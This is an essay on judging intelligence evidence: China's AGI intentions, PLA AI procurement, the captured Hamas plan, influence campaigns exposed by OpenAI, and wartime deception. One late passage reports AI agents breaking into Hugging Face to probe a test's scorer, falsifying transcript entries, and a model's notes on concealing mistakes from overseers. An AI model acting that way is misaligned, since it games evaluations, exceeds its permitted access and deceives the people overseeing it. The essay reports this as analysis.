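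Chinese companies are less ambiguous about their aims. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's aim is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI his company's main objective. These are adopted plans, but they belong to firms, not the state. In *AI and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two races, a barely controlled one between a handful of companies and another between the two superpowers. Lawfare published a different objection, that "race" is the wrong word for a competition that has no finish line and in which rivals quickly copy whatever the leader learns.

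Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke seem to have the stronger argument about what China's leadership had adopted by 2025, but they are less convincing about what it might be doing in secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government racing for AGI would leave it out of a public policy like AI Plus with probability 0.6, to avoid alarming Washington, and a government that isn't racing would leave it out with probability 0.95. An analyst who began at 50 per cent for "not racing" and then saw no mention of AGI should move only to about 61 per cent. China's shortage of advanced chips makes the inference harder, because a government that can't yet win a race may stress applications until it can, and its published plans would look the same as those of a government that doesn't intend to race.

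Behaviour that the two explanations predict differently would be better evidence. If a country's leaders thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage, they would probably concentrate scarce chips in one or two laboratories for training, restrict what researchers there publish, and set the laboratories deadlines. If they mainly wanted growth, they would spread subsidised computing among ordinary firms and let them use the chips to serve customers. Satellite and power data can help distinguish these two patterns.

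Chinese companies have also released many leading models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. It would be odd for a government in such a race to let companies give away their best models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report that November, called the releases a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent on China. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also expect Beijing to keep supporting open models, because they bring influence and goodwill. Companies that want foreign users have commercial reasons to release models anyway, so we can't tell from the releases how much of the strategy is Beijing's. But a strategy of spreading Chinese models abroad, even an adversarial one, is quite different from a race to AGI and would call for a different American response.

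### What the Chinese military tries to buy

A procurement notice is written at a low level, often by a single unit, but it is backed by funding. The unit also has to describe what it wants clearly enough for companies to bid, so it has little reason to bluff. CSET has used these notices in three studies to see whether the PLA's purchases match its doctrine.

In the 2021 study, CSET found 343 AI contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. So the PLA was pursuing intelligentization three years after Xi's speech, but AI accounted for only about 1.9 per cent of the public contracts it awarded between April and November 2020. The study estimated that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the US military.

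McFaul and colleagues used keyword searches and a language model to collect 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They studied the 338 organisations that had won at least two. State-owned companies and research institutes with old military ties made up 11 of the top 15. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, and these won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. This fits China's policy of drawing on civilian industry, though McFaul and colleagues say they can't tell whether the policy caused it.

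The number of notices rose by about 20 per cent (not 16, as McFaul and colleagues say), from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The 2,090 notices that included a price came to $535.5 million over the two years. This is about a sixth of what the 2021 estimate implies for the same period, so either that estimate was too high or most of the spending never appears in public notices. The second is easy to believe, since the data contains nothing classified.

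For the 2026 study, Probasco and colleagues turned from the PLA's purchases to its requests. They gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, used a language model to translate them, and read a large subset, checking the translations against the Chinese. Many requests fit the doctrine closely. Units wanted software to combine data from satellites, drones and ships, find American submarines, and advise commanders. In its 2017 plan, the State Council had wanted AI to support command decisions and "military deduction", a common translation of *tuiyan*, the usual Chinese term for war-gaming.

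Some requests seemed at odds with official statements. China says it opposes putting weapons in space, but units asked for algorithms to track satellites and work out their orientation. Probasco and colleagues interpret these requests cautiously because the notices were short and the Chinese for "target detection" is also the normal computing term for recognising an object in a picture.

The requests are good evidence of what PLA units are curious about. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system, so many were probably trials. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by purpose, so it is hard to say which purposes matter most to the PLA. They also couldn't tell whether anything companies delivered worked or went into service. Other researchers will struggle to check the work, because the notices are no longer online and the study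 does not cite them individually. CSET's *Letter from the Director* (2026) describes the contracting records as a way to assess what China will do before it does it, which may be true of a few programmes but is too strong a claim for most of these requests.

Procurement notices are most useful when they contradict a simple account of a government's strategy. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, report that many of the PLA's notices require domestic technology, consistent with Beijing's policy of self-reliance. Yet in May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that the PLA could not rely on American chips. Some units evidently want them anyway, though McFaul and Bresnick can't say how many chips the PLA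 uses.

The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters found similar demand but could not verify all of Jamestown's tenders, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Research papers can reveal methods that tenders would not. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026), a Reuters report on more than 80 papers and patents, describes one PLA unit that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise military source code and then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. But a paper only shows that some researchers tried a method, and they may have done so mainly to publish.

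### The parasite satellite

In its 2003 report to Congress on Chinese military power, the Pentagon cited a January 2001 Hong Kong newspaper article claiming that China had developed and tested a "parasitic microsatellite", which would attach itself to a larger satellite and destroy it on command. The Pentagon said it could not confirm this. In 2004 it cited the article again, this time adding that tests in space would come soon, and said it was still evaluating the claims. It named no other source in that year's section on space.

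Kulacki and Wright (2004) traced the story in *A Military Intelligence Failure?*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Using Chinese search engines, they found more than 70 versions, all of which seemed to come from one man, Hong Chaofei, who had posted the earliest in October 2000. Hong called himself a "military enthusiast", lived in a small town in Anhui province and ran an internet bulletin board about secret Chinese weapons. Another of these weapons was the "scaring bow", a device to make fighter pilots' instruments falsely show that an enemy had locked on to them.

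The newspaper had tidied up Hong's prose but kept his points in the same order and copied several passages verbatim. It had changed owners in 1999 and become more of a tabloid. A US government service then translated the article, and an American research centre cited it in 2002. The claim looked more respectable at each step, though nobody had added any evidence. Treating the 70 versions as separate reports would have been the same mistake as treating two reports from one informant as independent.

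Hong even began to treat American alarm as confirmation, writing in February 2003 that one could guess from it that China was almost ready to deploy the system.

Kulacki and Wright then turned to better sources, searching a database of more than 10 million Chinese articles. They found one mention of a parasite satellite, in a speculative sentence about the distant future. A secret programme would not appear there either, but Chinese engineers and officers did discuss other anti-satellite weapons in the open literature, so the lack of other mentions is some evidence against a parasite satellite programme.

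They took no position on whether China was building such a weapon. More than 20 years later, The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* covered research by CSET analysts describing PLA work on small robots that would latch onto enemy satellites. Even if the PLA one day deploys them, Hong's post was not evidence of it in 2000, because he would probably have written the same thing if no such programme existed.

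The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Questions About U.S. Intelligence on China* (2005) found the same problem in a quotation about anti-satellite weapons that a US Air Force intelligence centre had highlighted that year. The Chinese original was not an authoritative source, and the translation had significantly changed its meaning. Even an accurate translation may not be enough. In *Lost in Translation*, Kulacki (2006) recalls an American president's remarks on Chinese television, which the US interpreter translated correctly but so dully that viewers were confused and disappointed.

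### Reading American plans from Beijing

A Chinese analyst can rank American texts in the same way, as long as they account for Congress's control of funding. Laws and budgets come first, then orders from the president or the head of the Pentagon, then standing directives such as the one on autonomous weapons, and then military manuals. An essay by a serving major in a professional journal ranks near the bottom, and usually carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent official policy.

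In January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth set out the department's AI strategy in a memorandum. He called for an "AI-first" force, set up seven "pace-setting projects", told officials to get new commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release, and ordered them to put the phrase "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Hegseth was writing partly for voters, companies and Beijing, so his talk of AI dominance is weak evidence of his strategy. The deadlines and contract terms are stronger evidence because they are orders to his own staff. He was also willing to give up models the armed forces were already using to enforce the contract terms. When Anthropic refused in February to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, he moved to bar it from military work.

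A US official's high rank is weaker evidence of sincerity than the table might suggest. Ferguson estimates that about half of the US president's public statements are bluffs. For a Chinese reader, a routine line item in the defence budget may be better evidence of US strategy than a White House speech.

The PLA has good reason to read American plans closely, since the 2021 study found that it regards the United States as both a "strong enemy" and a model for developing AI. Probasco and colleagues found that some PLA units now want AI tools to gather and summarise foreign policy changes, laboratory research and think-tank reports. These tools will have to distinguish a Pentagon order from an essay by a major, and count 70 copies of the same story only once.

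## How can an analyst tell whether a captured attack plan will be carried out?

Government plans usually name the office that approved them, but captured attack plans often don't, so the analyst has to check whether the attackers are training for the plan, paying for it or reporting progress on it. If they are, somebody has probably adopted it. Israel had this kind of evidence in 2023 and still dismissed the Hamas attack plan it had captured.

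### Jericho Wall

In May 2022, Israeli military intelligence obtained a detailed plan by Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, to invade southern Israel. Israeli officers code-named it "Jericho Wall". *Israel knew Hamas' attack plan more than a year ago* (Bergman and Goldman) describes a document of about 40 pages that gave no date for the attack. Hamas planned to begin with a barrage of rockets and use drones to knock out the cameras and automated machine guns along the border. Gunmen would then cross in large numbers on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider, take over Israeli cities and storm army bases, including a divisional headquarters. On 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked in much this way, killing nearly 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages, according to Michigan Public (2025).

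The army's Gaza Division, which defends that border, wrote in 2022 that it could not yet tell whether Hamas had fully accepted the plan. Israel National News reports that the heads of military intelligence and Southern Command saw the document that May, and that nobody knew whether it was a concrete plan or just a concept by its author, Raad Saad. Their uncertainty was reasonable based on the text alone. Forty pages of detail showed that a competent planner had spent time on the idea, but Hamas could have employed such a planner whether or not its leaders meant to attack.

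Over the following year, most senior officers came to see the plan as a framework for building up forces and not as something Hamas might soon carry out, according to ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*. They lacked good evidence for this view. Officials also called the plan aspirational, because they thought an attack on that scale was too difficult for Hamas.

Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, trace the dismissal to two beliefs. Israeli leaders thought Hamas did not want a war because it was content to govern Gaza and preside over modest economic growth. They also thought it lacked the means to fight one. The army assumed that Hamas could send about 70 attackers across the border, but Saad had planned for 4,000 and about 5,600 came. His plan was a much better guide to Hamas's capability than the army's estimate.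 Smith's old advice to the CIA, to reject courses of action as improbable but never as impossible, would have helped.

In July 2023 an experienced analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, warned that Hamas had held an intense, day-long exercise that resembled the plan. Bergman and Goldman report that a colonel in the Gaza Division dismissed her concerns. Shortly before the attack, a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200 identified as "V", apparently the same analyst, wrote in an email that this was an "operative, practiced plan" and that Hamas had forces who would know what to do when the order came. A lieutenant colonel replied to her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." According to ynet, only two or three fairly junior people in military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan.

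These officers dismissed the report of the exercise because they thought Hamas couldn't do what it was practising. Armed groups train to gain abilities they lack, so the officers should have revised their estimate of Hamas's capability in light of the exercise. Like the rehearsal in the data centre example, the exercise was also evidence about Hamas's will to attack.

Other evidence also suggested that Hamas was preparing to carry out the plan. In the year before the war, it changed its artillery to fire heavier barrages, prepared explosive drones to hit observation posts near the border, and improved its ability to breach the barrier. Each change might have had another purpose, but an analyst who had treated the plan as a list of things to watch for would have expected all three.

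Senior officers could have replied, correctly, that exercises and new equipment are to be expected when a force is being built up, but this should not have reassured them. Once Hamas had the force, the only remaining step was a decision by a few men to use it, which they could make in days and with little trace. The danger therefore grew as the build-up went on, because Israel could expect less warning, yet officers treated the label "force-building" as a reason to wait.

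Israel would have had reason enough to post more soldiers on the border even if its officers had put the chance of an attack in the coming year at only 5 per cent. If an attack would kill 1,200 people, a 5 per cent chance of one means an expected loss of 60 lives.

### Why the dismissal seemed right for so long

Hindsight makes it easy to forget how often a prediction of an attack would have failed. The Israeli army found that Hamas considered carrying out the plan as early as May 2021, during an 11-day war with Israel, the German broadcaster DW reports. According to ynet, wartime investigations and intelligence gathered in Gaza indicated that Hamas also came close to launching it around the spring holidays in both 2022 and 2023. An analyst who predicted an invasion in either spring would have been wrong, even though Hamas was close to launching one.

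Saad opposed carrying out his plan. He argued that Israel's response would devastate Gaza and bring down Hamas, and the group's leaders, Yahya Sinwar and Mohammed Deif, removed him as head of operations over the disagreement. So for a time the plan may well have been a genuine proposal that its author did not want adopted. An Israeli analyst who knew only about Saad's objections would have had good reason to call the plan aspirational, but learning that Sinwar and Deif had removed him would have given the analyst reason to think the opposite.

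Hamas came close to attacking at least twice, but Israeli intelligence missed this at the time, so officers could count each quiet year as evidence that Israel had deterred Hamas. A record of no attacks is weak evidence that an adversary doesn't intend to attack, unless the analyst would have noticed an attack that the adversary called off.

In the weeks before October 7, the army set up "red teams", groups of officers whose job was to question the prevailing view. They reported at the end of September that Sinwar was acting pragmatically and not seeking escalation, which was largely what everyone else thought. Their next conclusions were due in November.

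### What the Israeli inquiries found

Israel's inquiries have mostly agreed that the country had enough information. In March 2025 the Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, concluded that Israel had heard of the plan as early as 2018 but that the agency had not considered it a realistic threat. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that a General Staff meeting in July 2022 ordered preparations based on the plan, but no action followed. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, did not learn that the plan existed until towards the end of October 2023.

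Some of the senior officers who reviewed the plan in its last year did not know that Israel had found its core in 2018. The plan's age mattered because an organisation that is still adding operational detail after four or five years probably means to use the result, whereas a planner might write a single ambitious paper and forget about it. Sources told ynet that if commanders had known about the 2018 discovery, Southern Command might have asked for more troops and got them.

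An outside review of the army's investigations then found that none of them had covered the handling of the plan, according to The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel on Hamas attack*. The army appointed a retired general, Roni Numa, to examine it. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس* (July 2026) reports his team's preliminary view that Israel had the information but misinterpreted it. The belief that Hamas was deterred had persisted under three chiefs of staff. In Srugim's *הבכיר הביטחוני מטיל פצצה* (October 2026), a reserve general who had led one of the army's own investigations complained that the team had still not published its findings after ten months.

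That same month, the army closed its October 7 investigations and gave V a certificate of appreciation. Fabian reports in *At conference 3 years on from Oct. 7, IDF chief says military* that the army will now prepare for surprise attacks based on an enemy's capabilities rather than its intentions. This change addresses only one of the two beliefs that Hanauer and Connell identified. An army that thought Hamas could send at most 70 attackers would have prepared for 70, even if it distrusted Hamas's intentions.

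### A campaign against a Japanese politician

Israel learned how serious the plan was when Hamas carried it out. In a much smaller case, an AI company saw a draft plan and then, about two weeks later, a report on its execution. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a ChatGPT account that the company linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 this user asked the model to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. She became Japan's prime minister later that month. The user proposed to:

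1. post negative comments about Takaichi and amplify them;
2. attack her stance on immigration, partly by sending complaints to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents;
3. create online pressure over the cost of living, through fake accounts and local internet users;
4. accuse her of far-right leanings;
5. stir up anger about American tariffs, to distract people from relations with China;
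6. spread positive comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia.

The model refused, and the user didn't return until the end of October, when they asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report's five topics matched the first five parts of the draft, but it left out Inner Mongolia. The user claimed that the operation had asked unnamed Japanese influencers for support and had launched several hashtags, including one that meant "right-wing symbiont".

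OpenAI's investigators searched for that hashtag, which was so odd that few people would have used it by chance. They found it in a small number of posts on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art site, starting in late October. It appeared with memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right links and about the harm American tariffs were doing to Japanese farming. Most of the accounts were new. One YouTube channel opened on 27 October, and one Pixiv account made all its posts that day. In November, accounts began using a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag with the same memes. The YouTube channel used both versions with the same video, so the operators had probably noticed their awkward Japanese and corrected it.

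Hardly anyone saw any of this. By 28 November, the channel's most popular video had four views. The most-viewed meme the investigators found on Pixiv had 108 views, and posts on X typically got no reaction.

The user's other status reports covered a much larger effort, which the user called "cyber special operations". OpenAI could match some of these claims with public evidence, but often only in part:

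| What the user claimed | What investigators could find | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The operation launched an anti-Takaichi hashtag | The same rare hashtag, on new accounts, at the right time | Confirmed that somebody ran such a campaign |
| Platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days | Nothing, since platforms hold the records | OpenAI could not check it |
| It asked Japanese influencers for support | No names to look for | Only claimed |
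| Operators spread false news that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | A 2023 news report on mass-produced fake obituaries and gravestones | Event confirmed, authorship not |
| Thousands of abusive complaints led X to restrict the account of another critic, Hui Bo | X had restricted the account | Result confirmed, cause not |
| Operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | No name, and the contact left no public trace | OpenAI could not check it |
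| One province had 300 operators | Nothing independent | Only claimed |

The hashtag is the best evidence here. When the user wrote the report, very few posts contained it and almost nobody had seen them, so the user probably worked with the people who posted them. One X account that posted the hashtag in November had spent January insulting Teacher Li, a Chinese dissident whom the user also claimed to have harassed. The user could conceivably have claimed credit for someone else's failed campaign, but it is simpler to suppose that a single organisation was behind both the hashtag and the harassment.

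People who write status reports want to impress their superiors, which is a reason to distrust their claims of success and to find their admissions of failure more believable. This user admitted that platforms had removed accounts within days. In another update, the user counted more than 50,000 posts by the unit on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3 per cent) had received over 300 shares or comments.

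OpenAI also chose what to publish. A story about its model refusing to help is good for its reputation, and outsiders can search for the hashtag but can't read the user's requests. But the refusal made little difference to the campaign. The operators apparently went ahead with other tools, and the user's reports mention Chinese open-weight models.

An analyst who had only the mid-October draft would have had some reason to expect the campaign, even though the draft, as OpenAI describes it, included no date, budget or unit. The campaign was easy to carry out, since an operator can open a few accounts and post some memes in an afternoon, whereas Hamas had to train thousands of men and prepare to break through a fortified border. The easier a plan is to carry out, the less additional evidence an analyst should need before expecting the attack. The actor's record was further evidence, because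 in 2023 Meta had attributed an earlier campaign of the same type to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The draft was less useful for predicting what the operators would achieve.

### Plans for sale

Some plans that look like preparations for an attack are sales pitches to potential clients. In the same document, OpenAI describes a group of accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian media network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The main user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could offer to unnamed clients. These included running social media accounts, setting up a bilingual "investigative journalism" website about Africa and placing paid articles in French-language media.

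The user also had ChatGPT edit a proposal for what seemed to be an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The team would recruit local agents and organise large events. Other requests concerned an information campaign in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the electoral process in Burundi and Cameroon, and options for Madagascar, including inflaming protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

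That figure is the price in a sales pitch, so it doesn't show that anyone has adopted the plan or set money aside. The project needs a customer, and the analyst doesn't know whether one exists. A seller will write the same confident proposal whether the client has nearly signed or has never heard of the company. Useful evidence would be a contract, a payment, or staff arriving in the country.

OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched the proposals. This is weak evidence that nobody bought them, because OpenAI has no special knowledge of political meetings in Bujumbura. A matching event would not have proved that a plan was carried out, either. Mass protests brought down Madagascar's government in October 2025, but anger over water and power cuts was enough to explain them without a Russian consultant. To credit Rybar, an analyst would have to find its agents or its money,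 and OpenAI did not claim that either was involved.

The same user's more routine work did leave traces. In one case the user generated seven short posts with a single request, and six of them appeared on X under six different accounts. A post from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers got 57, so the size of the audience probably mattered more than the text. Rybar's associates could evidently write propaganda and get it posted, which makes the online part of the African proposals more believable than the part about local agents and large events.

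GoLaxy, a Chinese company, is harder to judge. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security has published a 399-page archive of documents about its work. In *The GoLaxy Documents*, Goldstein and Benson call it a state-aligned firm that harvests data, builds precise profiles of people and "deploys AI-driven propaganda at scale". The New York Times reported in August 2025 that the documents showed the company had collected information on 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied building a network of automated accounts and said its products relied mainly on public data.

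Each part of Vanderbilt's description needs different evidence. A company's files can be good evidence that it collects data, particularly if they contain the data. Deployment leaves traces elsewhere, such as accounts and posts that investigators can match to the files, as OpenAI did with the hashtag. Showing that the propaganda worked would require evidence that real people saw it and changed their minds or behaviour.

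GoLaxy's own papers are weakest as evidence of whether its product works. A company that sells persuasion would tell customers that its product persuades people whether or not it did. A detailed profile of a senator does not show that anyone can influence the senator. Government customers may not test the product rigorously either. If their superiors judge them by the number of posts, as the status reports of the Chinese police user suggest, they might keep paying for software that produces thousands of posts nobody reads. An analyst could reasonably treat the files as evidence of what GoLaxy is trying to build and what it thinks Chinese officials will buy, while leaving open whether the product works.

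### Signs that someone has adopted a plan

None of these four sets of documents lacked detail, so the amount of detail is a poor test of adoption. What distinguishes the plans that went ahead is evidence that people other than the author had started to act on them. Most such signs have a weaker version that a planner or salesman could produce alone:

| Sign | Good evidence of adoption | Weaker version |
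|---|---|---|
| Named units | Orders that give tasks to units that already exist | A description of the team that somebody would recruit |
| Money | A payment or signed contract | An estimated budget or a price |
| Rehearsal | Units practise the plan's particular steps together | Training that would suit many plans |
| Equipment | Purchases or changes that fit the plan's unusual needs | A list of things to buy |
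| Dates | A date on which other preparations depend | A vague target, such as "next year" |
| Revision | New versions that solve practical problems | New versions that are only more ambitious |
| Leadership | Leaders overrule or remove an opponent of the plan | Planners are still trying to persuade them |
| Completed steps | A report with details that outsiders can check | A report of success with nothing to check |

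By the summer of 2023, Israel had strong evidence of rehearsal, equipment and revision for Jericho Wall, but no date. OpenAI had none of these signs when it saw the draft plan for the campaign against Takaichi. Two weeks later it had a report of completed steps that it could check, and a revised hashtag followed in November. The Rybar proposals included a price and a description of a team, which are both weaker forms of evidence.

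The strongest sign that a plan will be carried out is a checkable report that some of its steps have been completed, but by then it is too late to prevent those steps. Rehearsals and unusual purchases come earlier, and someone who is only dreaming is less likely to bother with them because they take effort and money. Leadership disputes would be very informative if analysts could see them, but Israel seems to have learned about Saad's removal from captured papers and prisoners only after the war began, and it may not be sure the story is true.

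A date in a captured plan is good evidence that the plan will be carried out, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it won't be. Hamas's planners left the date out of a document that Hamas later followed closely, presumably because the leaders would decide when to attack. Any plan that depends on surprise or on the other side lowering its guard probably omits the date for the same reason.

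These signs show whether a group has adopted a plan more reliably than they show when it will act. Hamas trained for years and twice came close to attacking before it did. Four well-known cases can't establish how often groups that rehearse an attack carry it out. A group that has planted a document can also stage some of the signs.

Analysts can at least decide in advance what would change their minds. When the Gaza Division admitted in 2022 that it could not tell whether Hamas had accepted the plan, it could have written down that it would treat a large exercise following the plan's steps as acceptance and then ask for reinforcements. The colonel who called the analyst's scenario imaginary a year later could still have rejected the warning, but he would have had the harder task of explaining why the division's own test no longer applied.

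### AI agents as attackers

When the attackers are AI agents, analysts may have evidence that they almost never get about human attackers. After agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators had the agents' messages to one another and a record of their reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR infers that the agents, who were taking a cybersecurity test, mainly wanted to understand how its automated scorer worked and were less interested in stealing the answers. This is plausible because the agents wrote the messages to coordinate their work, and false ones would have misled their own partners. But METR found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Those it found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not exclude better-hidden ones. There was also far too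 much text for people to read, so METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it considered unreliable. They ran on one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it. OpenAI agreed the scope with METR in advance and could remove confidential information, though METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the text discloses. Garfinkle (2026), in *‘Be transparent only if asked’*, describes a separate disclosure by OpenAI about notes that a model left for itself during training, with advice on concealing mistakes from the people overseeing it. The model stated its intention to conceal openly in the notes, so they are more reason to doubt what a model tells its overseers than what it writes for itself or for other agents. METR is therefore probably right about what most of these agents wanted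 that week, but it did not investigate whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

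## How do misleading plans come to be believed?

People believe a planted plan when it reaches them through a channel they trust, survives the checks they can make, and agrees with something they already suspect. A British operation in 1943 shows how these conditions work together.

### Operation Mincemeat

By the spring of 1943 the Allies had almost driven the German and Italian armies out of North Africa, and Sicily was their obvious next target. Two British intelligence officers, Ewen Montagu and Charles Cholmondeley, wanted Germany to expect landings in Greece and Sardinia instead. They obtained the body of Glyndwr Michael, a homeless man who had died after eating rat poison, dressed it as a Royal Marines officer called Major William Martin and chained a briefcase to it. On 30 April a submarine left the body in the sea off Huelva, in southern Spain.

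The most important paper in the briefcase was a personal letter from General Archibald Nye in London to General Harold Alexander in North Africa. Nye wrote it himself, so it sounded like one general gossiping to another. He mentioned a coming attack on Greece and a second operation further west, and said the Allies would pretend to threaten Sicily as cover for the second. In another letter, Lord Mountbatten made a joke about sardines that hinted at Sardinia. Naming Sicily as the pretence was the cleverest part, because Germans who noticed the real preparations against Sicily could dismiss them as a trick.

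The letters also gave Germany two false alternatives to the real attack. *Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969), a study of deception in twentieth-century wars, recommends this as the most practical design. If a deceiver offers only one false alternative and the target doesn't believe it, the target will probably expect the real attack, whereas with two it may still guess wrong.

Montagu and Cholmondeley chose Huelva because a German agent there, Adolf Clauss, was on good terms with Spanish officials. The story also had a precedent from September 1942, when an aircraft crashed off Cádiz and the body of a British courier washed ashore with a letter about the coming landings in North Africa.

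The British planted personal items in Martin's pockets, including love letters and a photograph from a fiancée, a bill for her engagement ring, a letter from his bank about an overdraft and two theatre ticket stubs. These made it easy to imagine a real man. But they should hardly have affected whether the Germans thought the official letters he carried were genuine, because a careful forger would certainly include the kinds of things a real officer might carry.

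The Germans had to work to get the letters, and that effort probably made the letters more convincing. The Spanish navy would not give the briefcase to Clauss and sent it to Madrid, while British officials exchanged worried messages about it in a cipher they knew Germany could read. Spanish officers removed the letters without breaking the seals, let German intelligence copy them and returned everything to the British. Plans that are too easy to get can arouse suspicion, as they did in 1940 when some Allied officers doubted genuine German plans recovered from an aircraft that had crashed at Mechelen.

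In Berlin, the army staff that assessed the western Allies declared the letters genuine. Spanish doctors had certified that Martin drowned, and his papers were consistent with one another. But the British had supplied nearly all the evidence, and they also controlled Germany's agents in Britain, so Berlin had no independent source on Martin. In his history *Operation Mincemeat* (2010), Ben Macintyre wonders whether the head of that staff, Alexis von Roenne, vouched for letters he did not believe. Von Roenne secretly opposed Hitler, and the Nazis executed him in 1944.

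In mid-May the British decrypted a German warning based on the letters. Mussolini still expected an attack on Sicily, but Hitler told Admiral Dönitz that he disagreed. Hitler also sent an armoured division from France to Greece. By Whaley's count, German strength in the Balkans rose from 7 to 13 divisions between 7 May and 10 July, the day the Allies landed in Sicily.

Mincemeat alone doesn't explain all six extra divisions. Hitler had long worried about losing the Balkans, which supplied him with oil and metals, and he expected to have to replace the Italian garrisons there if Italy gave up. The Allies were also pretending in other ways to have a large army in Egypt. Over the same weeks, Germany increased its forces in Italy from 2 divisions to 7. The letters probably sped up and enlarged a troop movement that Hitler was already inclined to order.

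### One story through several channels

To mislead Germany about the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies spread the same false story through many channels. In the southern half of Operation Fortitude, they invented an army group in south-east England, supposedly under General George Patton, that would make the main landing near Calais. Radio operators sent the messages that such a force would have sent, workers built dummy landing craft, and bombers hit the Calais area as well as Normandy. Double agents reported seeing the troops. One of them, Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo, claimed to run more than 20 sub-agents, but he and his British case officer had made them all up.

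The many sources looked separate to a German analyst, but one group of planners had coordinated them all. *Deception Maxims*, a CIA study from about 1980, concluded that deception gets harder as the target gains channels of information, but that the target is more likely to believe a lie when the deceiver controls more of those channels.

The Allies could also see how well the story was working. In late May Hitler told the Japanese ambassador, Hiroshi Oshima, that he expected the Allies to make diversionary landings, including one in Normandy or Brittany, before the main attack across the Strait of Dover. Oshima reported this to Tokyo in a cipher that the Americans had broken. A deceiver with such feedback can strengthen the parts of the story that the target doubts and drop the parts that the target hasn't noticed. An analyst who suspects deception therefore has good reason to keep that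 suspicion secret.

On the night of the landings, the British let Garbo send the Germans a true warning, timed to arrive too late to help them. It did almost no harm to the invasion and made him more credible. Three days later he reported that Normandy was a diversion meant to draw German reserves away from Calais. This explained away the strongest evidence against a main attack at Calais, which was the size of the invasion in Normandy. Daniel and colleagues note that powerful German forces stayed near Calais for six weeks after D-Day, waiting for a landing that never came.

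### Confirming existing beliefs

German commanders had their own reasons to expect a landing at Calais, which offered the shortest crossing and the most direct route to Germany. The CIA study's first maxim, Magruder's principle, is that reinforcing a target's existing belief is generally easier than changing it.

Bayes' rule shows how much easier it is to mislead someone who already leans towards the false belief. Say a deceiver needs Germany to be 90 per cent sure that the Allies will land at Calais. If Germany already puts the chance at 80 per cent, the false evidence has to seem only 2.25 times as likely if the Allies are going to Calais as if they aren't. If Germany starts at 20 per cent, the evidence has to seem 36 times as likely. A forger can manage the shift from 80 per cent with a few reports, but the shift from 20 per cent would take something close to proof.

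People also hold on to their beliefs more than Bayes' rule justifies. In an essay in Daniel and colleagues' book, the CIA analyst Richards Heuer argues that even people warned about deception tend to keep their first hypothesis and favour evidence that fits it.

A deceiver can exploit the trust earned by an honest record. *Deception*, a 1972 paper by the American warning specialists Davis and Grabo, describes how the Soviet Union covered its preparations to invade Czechoslovakia in 1968 by announcing military exercises. Its earlier announcements of exercises had always been accurate, so many American analysts reported the new ones as fact. Some went on describing the supposed exercises after the invasion. Davis and Grabo conclude that a state has to be truthful most of the time if it wants people to believe its important lies. An actor's past accuracy is still worth using as a base rate,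 but it gives the least protection against an actor that has been truthful so that people will believe one later lie.

Planted war plans also played a part in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Deception Recognition* (McPherson, 2010) retells an account from the memoir of General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion. Iraqi intelligence recruited an American officer who was secretly working for the United States, and he gave the Iraqis false top-secret plans. Iraq kept many of its divisions facing north while the main attack came from the south. But Franks was describing his own success, and Iraq had good reason to expect an attack from the north anyway, because Washington had openly asked Turkey to let an American division cross its territory.

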